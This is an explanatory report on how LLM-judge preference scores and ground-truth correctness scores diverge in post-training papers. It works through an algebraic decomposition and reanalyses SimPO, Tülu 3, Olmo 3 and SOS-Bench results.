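# Preference scores and correctness scores in reports of LLM alignment results

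## How the two kinds of score are produced and when they must disagree

Preference scores and correctness scores are the two main kinds of score in papers that claim to have made a large language model (LLM) better aligned, which in this literature means more helpful, honest or harmless. A preference score comes from a judge, either a person or another LLM, who decides how good the model's answers are, usually by comparing them with another model's. A correctness score is the share of answers that match a known truth. The two scores often give the same ranking of a pair of models. When they don't, a paper's conclusion depends on which score is in its results table.

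### Post-training and the results table

Developers first train an LLM to continue text, using a very large amount of it. The resulting model can finish a paragraph but makes a poor assistant, because it may continue a question with another question. Post-training is everything developers do to the model's parameters after that point, and Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, describe it as typically having two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers, which produces the SFT checkpoint. In the second, preference optimisation, they take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which one is better, and train the model to be more likely to produce answers like the better one. DPO (direct preference optimisation) and SimPO (simple preference optimisation) are two methods for this second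 stage.

A paper that proposes a new recipe normally reports its results in a table. The first row holds the SFT checkpoint, the rows below hold the same model after each competing recipe, and each column is a benchmark, which is a set of prompts plus a rule for scoring the answers. Feuer and colleagues observe that many recent papers report mainly or only benchmarks scored by an LLM judge, while their abstracts claim better reasoning, more accurate responses and less harm. Whether a judge's preferences can support those claims depends on how an answer is turned into a score.

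### One answer through both pipelines

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of LLM judges, includes a math problem that asks for the total price of five science-fiction novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 dollars each and two philosophy books at 45 dollars each. The correct answer is 280 dollars. One model answered 115 and another answered 295.

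In the preference pipeline, a script pastes the question and both answers into a prompt for the judge, in this case GPT-4. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The judge must briefly explain its choice, then finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Accuracy is one of six considerations, and the prompt doesn't include the correct answer.

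GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but then added them to get 295 and judged the second answer correct. When GPT-4 was given the same question without the answers, it got 280, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that the answers had misled it. They also tested it on ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders, and it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 was first shown a reference solution that it had written independently.

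The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they run every comparison twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. The judge can also grade a single answer on its own, from 1 to 10, using the same six considerations.

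The next step turns verdicts into a score. The simplest is the raw win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's, with a tie usually worth half a win. If many models meet in many different pairings, a plain win rate depends on who happened to face whom, and researchers fit a Bradley-Terry score instead. Each model i gets a strength θ_i, and the probability that i beats j is

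p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_j − θ_i))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model with a lead of 1 in strength wins about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Leaderboards often stretch the scale so that, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of roughly 10 to 1. Predictions depend only on the differences between models, so adding 100 points to every model changes none of them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore set one model's strength to zero in *Chatbot Arena*.

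Correctness scoring takes the same answer of 295 dollars but does not compare it with another answer. A program extracts the final answer, for instance whatever follows the words "The answer is", and compares it with the stored reference answer, 280. The two differ, so the answer scores zero, as does the answer of 115. A correct answer scores one, and accuracy is the average score over all questions. When a correct answer can be worded in many ways, an LLM that sees the reference answer may do the comparison. A model that declines to answer also scores zero, unless the benchmark counts abstentions separately.

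Answer extraction is the weak point of correctness scoring, because a program cannot give credit for an answer it cannot find. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) therefore left out models whose answers they could parse 90% of the time or less.

The preference pipeline records a win for the model that answered 295, while the correctness pipeline records a failure for both models. A pair is discriminative if exactly one answer is correct, and non-discriminative if both are right or, as here, both are wrong. Most disagreements between the two kinds of score come from non-discriminative pairs.

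### The benchmarks in the columns

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, is one of four preference benchmarks that appear often. Visitors to its public website type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site computes Bradley-Terry scores from these votes and had collected over 3 million of them by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

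*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 demanding prompts filtered from 200,000 in Chatbot Arena. An LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4-0314, on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts the resulting 1,000 judgments per model into a win rate against the baseline.

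*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes and revises AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with 805 fixed instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answer to each instruction and also acts as the judge, outputting a probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of those probabilities. The length-controlled win rate is a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

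MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, role-play and maths. Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions by hand. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 replies from 1 to 10, and the average grade is the score.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level maths word problems used to score correctness, with about 1,000 kept for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. A solution counts as correct if its final number is right, even if the reasoning is faulty.

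MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. Every question has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023).

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. According to *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), it has 541 prompts, each with constraints that a program can check, such as replying in JSON or including a keyword. The strictest of the four scores in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) counts a prompt as correct only if the answer meets every constraint. A looser score accepts an answer with a line of small talk before the JSON, in the example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*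 (2025). IFEval is still in use, though *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) pairs it with IFBench, a newer and harder test that has 58 types of constraint, compared with IFEval's 25.

### What each score is for

Much of what people ask an assistant has no single right answer. One MT-Bench question is a request for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up is to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A program can check the follow-up, but there is no ground truth for the blog post. Chiang and colleagues argue that for many complex tasks a definitive ground truth is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable. Preference scores exist for this kind of request. An LLM judge is a cheap and fairly good substitute for human readers. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with their human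 experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures measure agreement with people's preferences, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

Zheng and colleagues also report a case in which the two kinds of score rank two models in opposite order. LLaMA-13B is a base model with no fine-tuning. Vicuna-7B is a smaller model from the same family, and Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one version of it on only about 3,000 selected conversations. LLaMA-13B scored higher than this version on MMLU (47.0% to 37.3%) but lower on MT-Bench (2.61 to 5.95 out of 10). Vicuna is the better choice for a chatbot, and someone who looked only at accuracy would pick the wrong model. But these results would be poor evidence that fine-tuning on conversations had given the smaller model more knowledge. Zheng and colleagues interpret them as showing that a small, high-quality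 set of conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, without significantly improving its MMLU score.

A win rate doesn't measure how good a model is in absolute terms. A model can win 90% of its comparisons because it is excellent or because the baseline is poor. Remeli and Hardt list this as a limitation of their own method: if every model fails a task, the Bradley-Terry scores still rank them, and the ranking doesn't show that they all failed. Accuracy does measure an absolute level, though only on the questions in the test. A model's score of 65% on GSM8K doesn't depend on how other models perform.

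A win rate can miss a decline in voters' satisfaction with both models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise remained after they checked for changes in the prompts and the website, so they attributed it to voters becoming harder to please. Over 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so a win rate computed from those votes would have stayed flat. Some analyses, such as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, exclude every "both are bad" vote before fitting their scores.

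### How a less accurate model wins

A little algebra shows when the two scores must disagree. The decomposition below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Take two models, A and B, and a set of prompts that all have a ground truth. On a share a of the prompts only A is right. On a share b only B is right. On the remaining share c, both are right or both are wrong, so a + b + c = 1. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the right answer on a discriminative pair, and let s be the chance that it picks A on a non-discriminative pair, with a tie counted as half. Then A's win rate W is

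W = aq + b(1 − q) + cs

Subtract one half from both sides, writing it on the right as (a + b + c)/2, and the terms regroup:

W − 1/2 = (a − b)(q − 1/2) + c(s − 1/2)

The accuracy gap between the models is a − b, because the prompts that both get right cancel out. The first term is therefore this gap multiplied by at most one half, even for a perfect judge. The second term is the judge's preference between the models on pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, weighted by how common such pairs are. That preference need not depend on accuracy, so it can favour either model. In practice it may well favour the more accurate one. Remeli and Hardt found that the more accurate model tended to win these pairs too, and that a ranking built from them alone ordered about 84% of all pairs of models the same way as accuracy did. The example below assumes a judge that favours the less accurate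 model on these pairs.

Let a = 0.10, b = 0.15 and c = 0.75, with both models right on 0.50 of the prompts and both wrong on 0.25. A's accuracy is then 60% and B's is 65%. Suppose the judge picks the right answer 85% of the time when only one model is right (q = 0.85), and prefers A's style 65% of the time when both are right or both are wrong (s = 0.65). The first term is −0.05 × 0.35 = −0.0175 and the second is 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. They add up to 0.095, so A wins 59.5% of the comparisons despite being five points less accurate. On the 400-point scale, that is a lead of about 67 points.

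In general, the less accurate model A comes out ahead whenever

s > 1/2 + (b − a)(q − 1/2)/c

With these numbers the threshold is 52.3%, so a very slight preference for A on the non-discriminative pairs is enough to flip the order. The table varies one factor at a time.

| Change from the example | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 65% | 59.5% |
| The judge always spots the right answer (q = 1) | 60% | 65% | 58.75% |
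| The judge barely does better than chance (q = 0.57) | 60% | 65% | 60.9% |
| Fewer non-discriminative pairs (a = 0.185, b = 0.235, c = 0.58) | 60% | 65% | 56.95% |
| The judge has no taste for A's manner (s = 0.5) | 60% | 65% | 48.25% |
| A much wider accuracy gap (a = 0.05, b = 0.35, c = 0.60) | 45% | 75% | 48.5% |

I think the second row is the most surprising. Replacing a good judge with an infallible one lowers A's score by less than a point, because the judge's skill only matters on the quarter of prompts where exactly one model is right. A wide accuracy gap or a judge with no leaning restores the order. But a wide gap isn't guaranteed in post-training papers. Different recipes applied to one SFT checkpoint may well produce models with similar accuracy, and then a small difference in manner is enough to decide the comparison.

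Two of the changed values have some support in measurements. The fourth row uses c = 0.58 because Remeli and Hardt found almost 58% of their pairs to be non-discriminative, on benchmarks where they could check every answer. The third row's value of q is close to the 56.57% that GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt scored overall on *JudgeBench* (2024). Because JudgeBench tests LLM judges, its pairs need not resemble those in an ordinary comparison of two models, where q could easily be higher.

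A reader also cannot tell from the win rate alone which model is more accurate. If a = 0.35, b = 0.08 and c = 0.57, q stays at 0.85 and the judge has no leaning, A wins 59.45% of the time. That is almost the same as in the first example, but A is now 27 points more accurate than B instead of five points less.

A high s can be legitimate. If both answers are right and A's is clearer or better organised, the judge should pick A, and users would probably agree. But s also rises if A just writes longer answers or uses more bold type. The value of s reflects every difference except correctness, whether or not it improves the answer, and the win rate combines all these differences.

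The decomposition assumes, for simplicity, that style affects only the non-discriminative pairs. Remeli and Hardt found some evidence for this. They took pairs of answers to reasoning problems and added "echo", needless repetition after the final answer, to one answer in each pair. When both answers were right or both wrong, the judge strongly preferred the answer without echo. When exactly one was right, they detected no effect. Their judge was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and echo is only one stylistic flaw, so a weaker judge or a more appealing style might give a different result. If style also affected the discriminative pairs, so that the judge recognized A's right answers 90% of the time and B's only 80%, the less accurate model would win 60.75% of the comparisons instead of 59.5%.

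## One paper, two rankings: the SimPO results tables

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed SimPO, a new method of preference optimisation, and scored the resulting models for both preference and correctness. Their main results table holds scores from LLM judges, and an appendix holds accuracies on six tests with known answers. The abstract uses the judges' scores to report that SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. The models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, are long out of date, but the tables are still useful because they give both kinds of score for nine methods applied to four starting points.

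### What SimPO changes

DPO and SimPO each define a reward for an answer y to a prompt x, and train the model until the better answer in a pair (the winner) has a higher reward than the worse one (the loser). In DPO the reward is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint, and β is a constant. SimPO drops the frozen copy and divides by the answer's length |y|, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words):

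r(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π(y|x)

SimPO also requires the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a margin γ. The argument for dropping the reference model is that a model uses only its own token probabilities when it writes an answer. Meng and colleagues found that among the training pairs where DPO's reward favoured the winner, almost half still had a higher average log-probability per token for the loser. When they removed the division by length, SimPO's length-controlled win rate in one setting fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

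### Nine methods in two orders

Meng and colleagues began their Mistral-Base setting by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 200,000 conversations to get an SFT checkpoint. They then trained that checkpoint with each of nine methods on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. The methods differ in their loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises, and in settings tuned for each method. Four of the loss functions include an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the winning answer.

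| Method | SFT term | Length-controlled win rate | Rank | GSM8K | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | 8.4% | – | 28.13% | – |
| SimPO | no | 21.5% | 1 | 22.21% | 6 |
| R-DPO | no | 17.4% | 2 | 18.12% | 8 |
| DPO | no | 15.1% | 3 | 21.76% | 7 |
| ORPO | yes | 14.7% | 4 | 42.15% | 1 |
| KTO | no | 13.1% | 5 | 38.51% | 2 |
| IPO | no | 11.8% | 6 | 27.14% | 5 |
| RRHF | yes | 11.6% | 7 | 4.78% | 9 |
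| SLiC-HF | yes | 10.9% | 8 | 33.74% | 3 |
| CPO | yes | 9.8% | 9 | 33.06% | 4 |

SimPO more than doubles the SFT checkpoint's win rate but loses almost six points on GSM8K. ORPO's win rate rises less than half as much, but its GSM8K score rises by 14 points. The top three methods by win rate all score below the SFT checkpoint on GSM8K. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so the scores of SimPO and the SFT checkpoint each have a standard error of a little over one point, and SimPO's drop is probably not due to chance.

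Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For these nine methods it is about −0.25, which Meng and colleagues don't report but which can be calculated from their tables. This is weak evidence by itself, because with nine items chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations beyond roughly ±0.7. The safest reading of the Mistral-Base results is that win rate is little help in identifying which method is best at maths.

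The other three settings show the same pattern, two of them much more strongly. Llama-3-Base repeats the procedure with Llama-3-8B. The two Instruct settings start from chat models released by Mistral and Meta. For these settings, Meng and colleagues had each model write five answers per prompt, then used PairRM, a model that ranks answers, to pick the best and worst as a training pair. In the table, the arrows run from the starting checkpoint to the SimPO model, and the last column gives the rank correlation over all nine methods.

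| Setting | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Correlation of win rate and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 → 21.5 | 28.13 → 22.21 | 60.10 → 59.21 | 40.35 → 50.68 | −0.25 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 → 32.1 | 40.49 → 35.25 | 60.40 → 60.53 | 66.81 → 68.40 | −0.47 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 → 22.0 | 46.32 → 31.54 | 64.88 → 64.00 | 45.33 → 59.46 | −0.73 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 → 44.7 | 68.69 → 50.72 | 67.06 → 65.63 | 51.66 → 60.70 | −0.85 |

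All 36 trained models (nine methods in each of four settings) have a higher length-controlled win rate than their starting checkpoint, but 29 have a lower GSM8K score. (For Llama-3-Base, another table in the paper gives different win rates for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, apparently because someone swapped the rows. With those win rates, the correlation is −0.75.) The order within Mistral-Instruct deserves little weight because all nine methods score within about five points of one another on GSM8K.

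These results do not show that preference optimisation made the models less accurate in general. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose in every setting, by ten points in Mistral-Base and 14 in Llama-3-Base. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is because the preference data include examples that stress truthfulness. MMLU scores barely changed. In Mistral-Base the average over all six accuracy tests rose from 57.34 to 59.27, so a paper that printed only this average could also have claimed a gain in correctness, and readers would not have seen the loss in maths.

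The two scores come from different prompts, so the opposite rankings also don't show that the judge preferred wrong answers. A judge can be right that SimPO's answers to AlpacaEval's instructions are better even if the same model gets worse at school maths. It would be a mistake to treat the win rate as evidence about maths or general capability.

### Why the maths scores fell

Meng and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the drop: the training data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and testing, and a failure to raise the probability of the preferred answers. Only the template mismatch would make the drop a measurement artefact. The other three would involve real changes in the model, though a developer might be able to avoid them.

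A chat template is the set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A model that has learned to answer inside the template may answer badly when a test leaves it out, or answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. GSM8K is more exposed to this than the other five tests, which are multiple-choice. In the appendix table it is also a five-shot test, with five solved examples before each question, and a model that has drifted towards a chatty style may stop copying their format. The RRHF model in Mistral-Base looks like an example of this. Its GSM8K score fell from 28.13% to 4.78% while its MMLU score fell by less than three points, which would be odd if the model had simply become worse at arithmetic.

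Meng and colleagues later re-tested a newer version of the Llama-3-Instruct model with ZeroEval, a test suite that gives no solved examples and uses one uniform set-up. The starting model scored 78.5% on GSM8K instead of 68.69%, so the set-up clearly affects the score. But SimPO's drop grew from 13 points in the five-shot test to 21, which a quirk of the five-shot format can't explain. The trained model may also have broken ZeroEval's format, and a count of unreadable answers would show whether it did. The re-test did not cover the Mistral models, so an artefact could still explain their results.

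The re-test also makes the MMLU result less reassuring. The same SimPO model lost about half a point on five-shot MMLU but almost seven points (61.7% to 54.9%) in ZeroEval.

The evidence is clearest for hyperparameters. After users complained about the released models' maths scores, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-Instruct at lower learning rates, which change the model less at each training step.

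| Model | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K (ZeroEval) | MMLU (ZeroEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate 4e-7 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate 5e-7 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate 1e-6 (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Halving the learning rate keeps two thirds of the gain in win rate and avoids nearly all of the loss in maths. The released model has the highest win rate of the three and by far the lowest accuracy. A developer who chose the learning rate by win rate alone would release this model, so the choice of score can affect which model gets released as well as how a paper describes it.

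The likelihood explanation rests on the fact that the loss depends only on the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's, which can grow while both answers become less probable. Suppose two answers of equal length both start with a log-probability of −20, and after training the winner is at −25 and the loser at −40. The gap in log-probability has grown from 0 to 15, as intended, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the winning answer. The effect could be worst in maths, because a right and a wrong solution may differ in a single token, as in 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. Lowering the probability of the wrong solution can then lower the probability of almost everything in the right one. Meng and colleagues observed that raising SimPO's margin γ lowered the average log-probability of winning answers.

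An SFT term works against this, and the four methods that have one mostly kept their maths scores. In both Llama-3 settings, all four had higher GSM8K scores and lower win rates than all five methods without the term. Much of the strong negative correlation in those settings therefore comes from this one design choice, which raises GSM8K scores and lowers win rates. The pattern is less consistent in the Mistral settings. In Mistral-Base, KTO came second in maths without an SFT term, while RRHF, which has one, came last.

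Meng and colleagues also tested the term directly by adding it to the newer Llama-3-Instruct version of SimPO. The GSM8K score rose from 55.65% to 64.06%, still below the starting model's 68.69%, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports a more extreme case among variants of DPO trained from the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct SFT checkpoint. Without a likelihood term, one variant averaged 38.2% on four maths tests early in training and 0.0% at the end. With the term and the same β, it finished at 46.5%. The score of zero suggests that the model had stopped writing usable answers. Neither experiment fully isolates the mechanism, since the extra term may also help just by limiting how far the model drifts.

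Training data matter, but they don't seem to fully explain the drop. For the newer version of Llama-3-Instruct, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger model for ranking answers. SimPO's GSM8K score rose from 50.72% to 55.65% and KTO's from 57.01% to 66.41%, but both stayed below the starting model's. UltraFeedback, the public dataset from the Base settings, isn't inherently bad for maths either. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports DPO runs on another SFT checkpoint, OLMo-2-7B, with five existing preference datasets. GSM8K scores rose with all five, including from 62.77% to 73.24% with UltraFeedback.

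Results for Google's Gemma-2-9B make a general law even less likely. SimPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its GSM8K score barely changed, from 87.4% to 88.0%. Changing the learning rate made little difference for Gemma, and Meng and colleagues leave open why Gemma 2 behaves differently from Llama 3. The SimPO version also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, so human voters preferred it too.

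### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Two later reports from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI give both kinds of score after each stage of post-training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their own models from scratch, with an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that writes out its reasoning first. Both teams used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. For RLVR, the Olmo 3 team also included chat prompts with rewards from an LLM judge.

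The table gives the scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. MATH is a set of maths problems harder than those in GSM8K.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 |
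| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 |

The SimPO pattern mostly disappears at the DPO stage. Win rates rose for all seven models, and MATH scores rose for five. GSM8K scores, which only the Tülu 3 report includes, rose at all three model sizes, from 76.2% to 84.3% for the 8B model. For the two models whose MATH scores fell under DPO, reinforcement learning then raised them above their pre-DPO level. DPO still lowered some other correctness scores. The 8B Tülu 3 model lost about two points on HumanEval, a coding test, and both Think models lost two to three points on IFEval.

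One likely reason for the difference is that these teams were tracking maths scores during development. Lambert and colleagues used both GSM8K and MATH to develop their recipe, so the Tülu 3 gains on those tests are somewhat flattering. Their pool of preference data also included about 35,000 maths prompts. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues paired winning responses from Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters with losing responses from the much less capable 0.6-billion-parameter version. These pairs differ in reasoning ability as well as in style.

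The gains can also disappear when the set-up changes. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) describes a rerun in which researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Tülu fine-tuning data and then applied DPO with the Tülu 3 preference data. The GSM8K score fell from 74.37% to 69.45%. Lambert and colleagues had measured a rise of eight points from nearly the same ingredients, but they used eight solved examples in the prompt instead of five, and their own training settings. Either difference could be responsible, so neither result alone supports a general conclusion about how DPO affects maths.

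In Olmo 3, MATH scores rise for all four models at the reinforcement-learning stage, but win rates fall for three. The fall for Instruct 7B is small and could be noise, since Ettinger and colleagues class AlpacaEval among their noisiest tests, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between repeated runs. The ten-point fall for Instruct 32B is far too large to be noise. The same model rose from 23.3% to 57.9% on AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition. Its DPO checkpoint therefore ranks clearly above the final model on win rate but far below it on maths.

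The rewards used in training seem to matter. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on IFEval-style instructions alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on a mixture that included the judge's rewards kept the AlpacaEval score high there, but the mixture didn't prevent a decline in longer training. The team extended the reinforcement learning of Think 32B from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its AlpacaEval win rate dropped another five points, to 69.1%, the same as the SFT checkpoint's. From SFT to the final model, AIME 2025 rose from 66.2% to 78.1% and the instruction-following test IFBench from 37.0% to 68.1%.

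## Style against facts: the SOS-Bench experiments

Feuer and colleagues tested more directly how a judge weighs a well-written answer against a correct one, which the SimPO tables can't show. They asked judges for separate grades and edited the answers that the judges read. They also built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), a large collection of tests with known answers, to measure how correctness changes when preference optimisation raises the score a judge gives. They conclude that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, though some of their results support this better than others.

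### Five grades from one judge

Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard-Auto's prompt so that the judge grades each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They defined each criterion and instructed the judge not to mix them, but did not specify how much each should count. The answers came from the Llama-3-8B base model, fine-tuned versions of it, several GPT models and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. Each model got an overall score and a score on each criterion. The table shows how closely each criterion's score followed the overall score, averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

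| Criterion | Correlation with overall score (Pearson) | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.04 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Feuer and colleagues infer that the judges gave most weight to style and completeness and almost none to conciseness. They think this explains why one 8B fine-tune ranked above GPT-4, since it had learned to give long, didactic and blandly polite answers to everything.

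However, a high correlation between style grades and verdicts doesn't show how much weight the judge gives to style. A judge could form an overall impression based only on correctness and then write the same grade next to "style". Its style grades would then correlate perfectly with its verdicts. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it is a serious possibility here because the judge writes all five grades and the verdict in a single response. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that LLMs often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. The choice of models also raises the correlations. OPT-125M is bad at everything and GPT-4 is good at most things, so almost any two measures of quality will rank them in the same order.

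The judges may not have applied the prompt's definition of style, which asks for varied sentences and a conversational tone, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Feuer and colleagues print one answer from the highest-scoring model, a Llama-3-8B trained on the Magpie dataset and then with DPO. The answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists almost entirely of lists under five headings, and ends with "Good luck!" If that answer is typical, the high style grades probably reflect a general impression of polish and effort.

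Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o to see how much the criteria overlapped. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores that could explain the correlations among many. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor (loadings of 0.81 to 0.84), which accounted for 41% of the variance. A second factor, on which correctness had the highest loading (0.57), accounted for another 12%. So GPT-4o's correctness grades contained some information of their own, but they shared much more with its style grades.

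Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for a halo in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They asked the judge to grade correctness, conciseness and style in separate calls, so that one grade could no longer influence the next. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Grading everything in one response therefore doesn't seem to explain why the rankings agree. There could still be a halo, because a judge grading only correctness still reads the whole answer, including its style. The rankings would also agree if the better models were better on every criterion. Separating these explanations would require comparing the correctness grades with a ground truth, which most of Arena-Hard's prompts lack.

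The same paper shows that the near-perfect correlations don't hold for single verdicts. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the five grades left 26% of the variance in its verdicts unexplained. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model used with its reasoning turned off, they left about 90% unexplained. After the Bradley-Terry fit, the five criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variance between models. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues object that this step hides the judge's inconsistency. The objection is partly fair, but averaging over 500 prompts is supposed to cancel random errors, and a regression with five predictors fits ten or twelve models closely anyway. Errors that point the same way on every prompt are more worrying, because averaging leaves them in the ranking.

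### One false fact against a change of tone

The second experiment avoids the halo problem by changing the answers instead of the judge's instructions. For each of four versions, Feuer and colleagues altered all of the Magpie + DPO model's answers in one way and had GPT-4o mini score them again. GPT-4o mini also rewrote the answers for three of the versions, under instructions to keep every factual claim.

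| Version | Alteration | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | Rewritten with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong | One important fact per answer changed by the researchers | 13% |
| Concise | Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | Rewritten in a rude, jeering tone | 96% |

The falls are relative to the starting score, so a model that started at 40 would drop to about 35 with a false fact in every answer, 15 with compressed answers and below 2 with sarcastic ones.

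The alterations behind this result, the most quotable in the paper, differ greatly in size. In the printed example, a user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files, and the model's answer has 24 list items. The wrong version changes one item to recommend leaving the extracted data inconsistently formatted "to facilitate easy querying". The sarcastic version adds a jeer to nearly every line. A fair comparison would put false statements and sarcastic remarks in the same number of lines.

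The judge may also have missed many of the errors. If GPT-4o mini detected only some of them and penalised those heavily, the 13% fall would reflect a lack of skill, equivalent to a low q in the decomposition above, and using a more capable judge might fix it. The fall would show a preference for style over facts only if GPT-4o mini detected the errors and gave them little weight.

The concise version lost some content as well as words. For the rewrite, Feuer and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to delete "helpful tips and commentary", and the printed example no longer explains what each PDF library is for. Part of the 63% fall may therefore be a fair penalty for a less complete answer. They give no confidence intervals for these falls, but they mention that the intervals on Arena-Hard scores can be as large as four points. The difference between falls of 8% and 13% is about two points for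 a model that starts at 40, so it may be noise.

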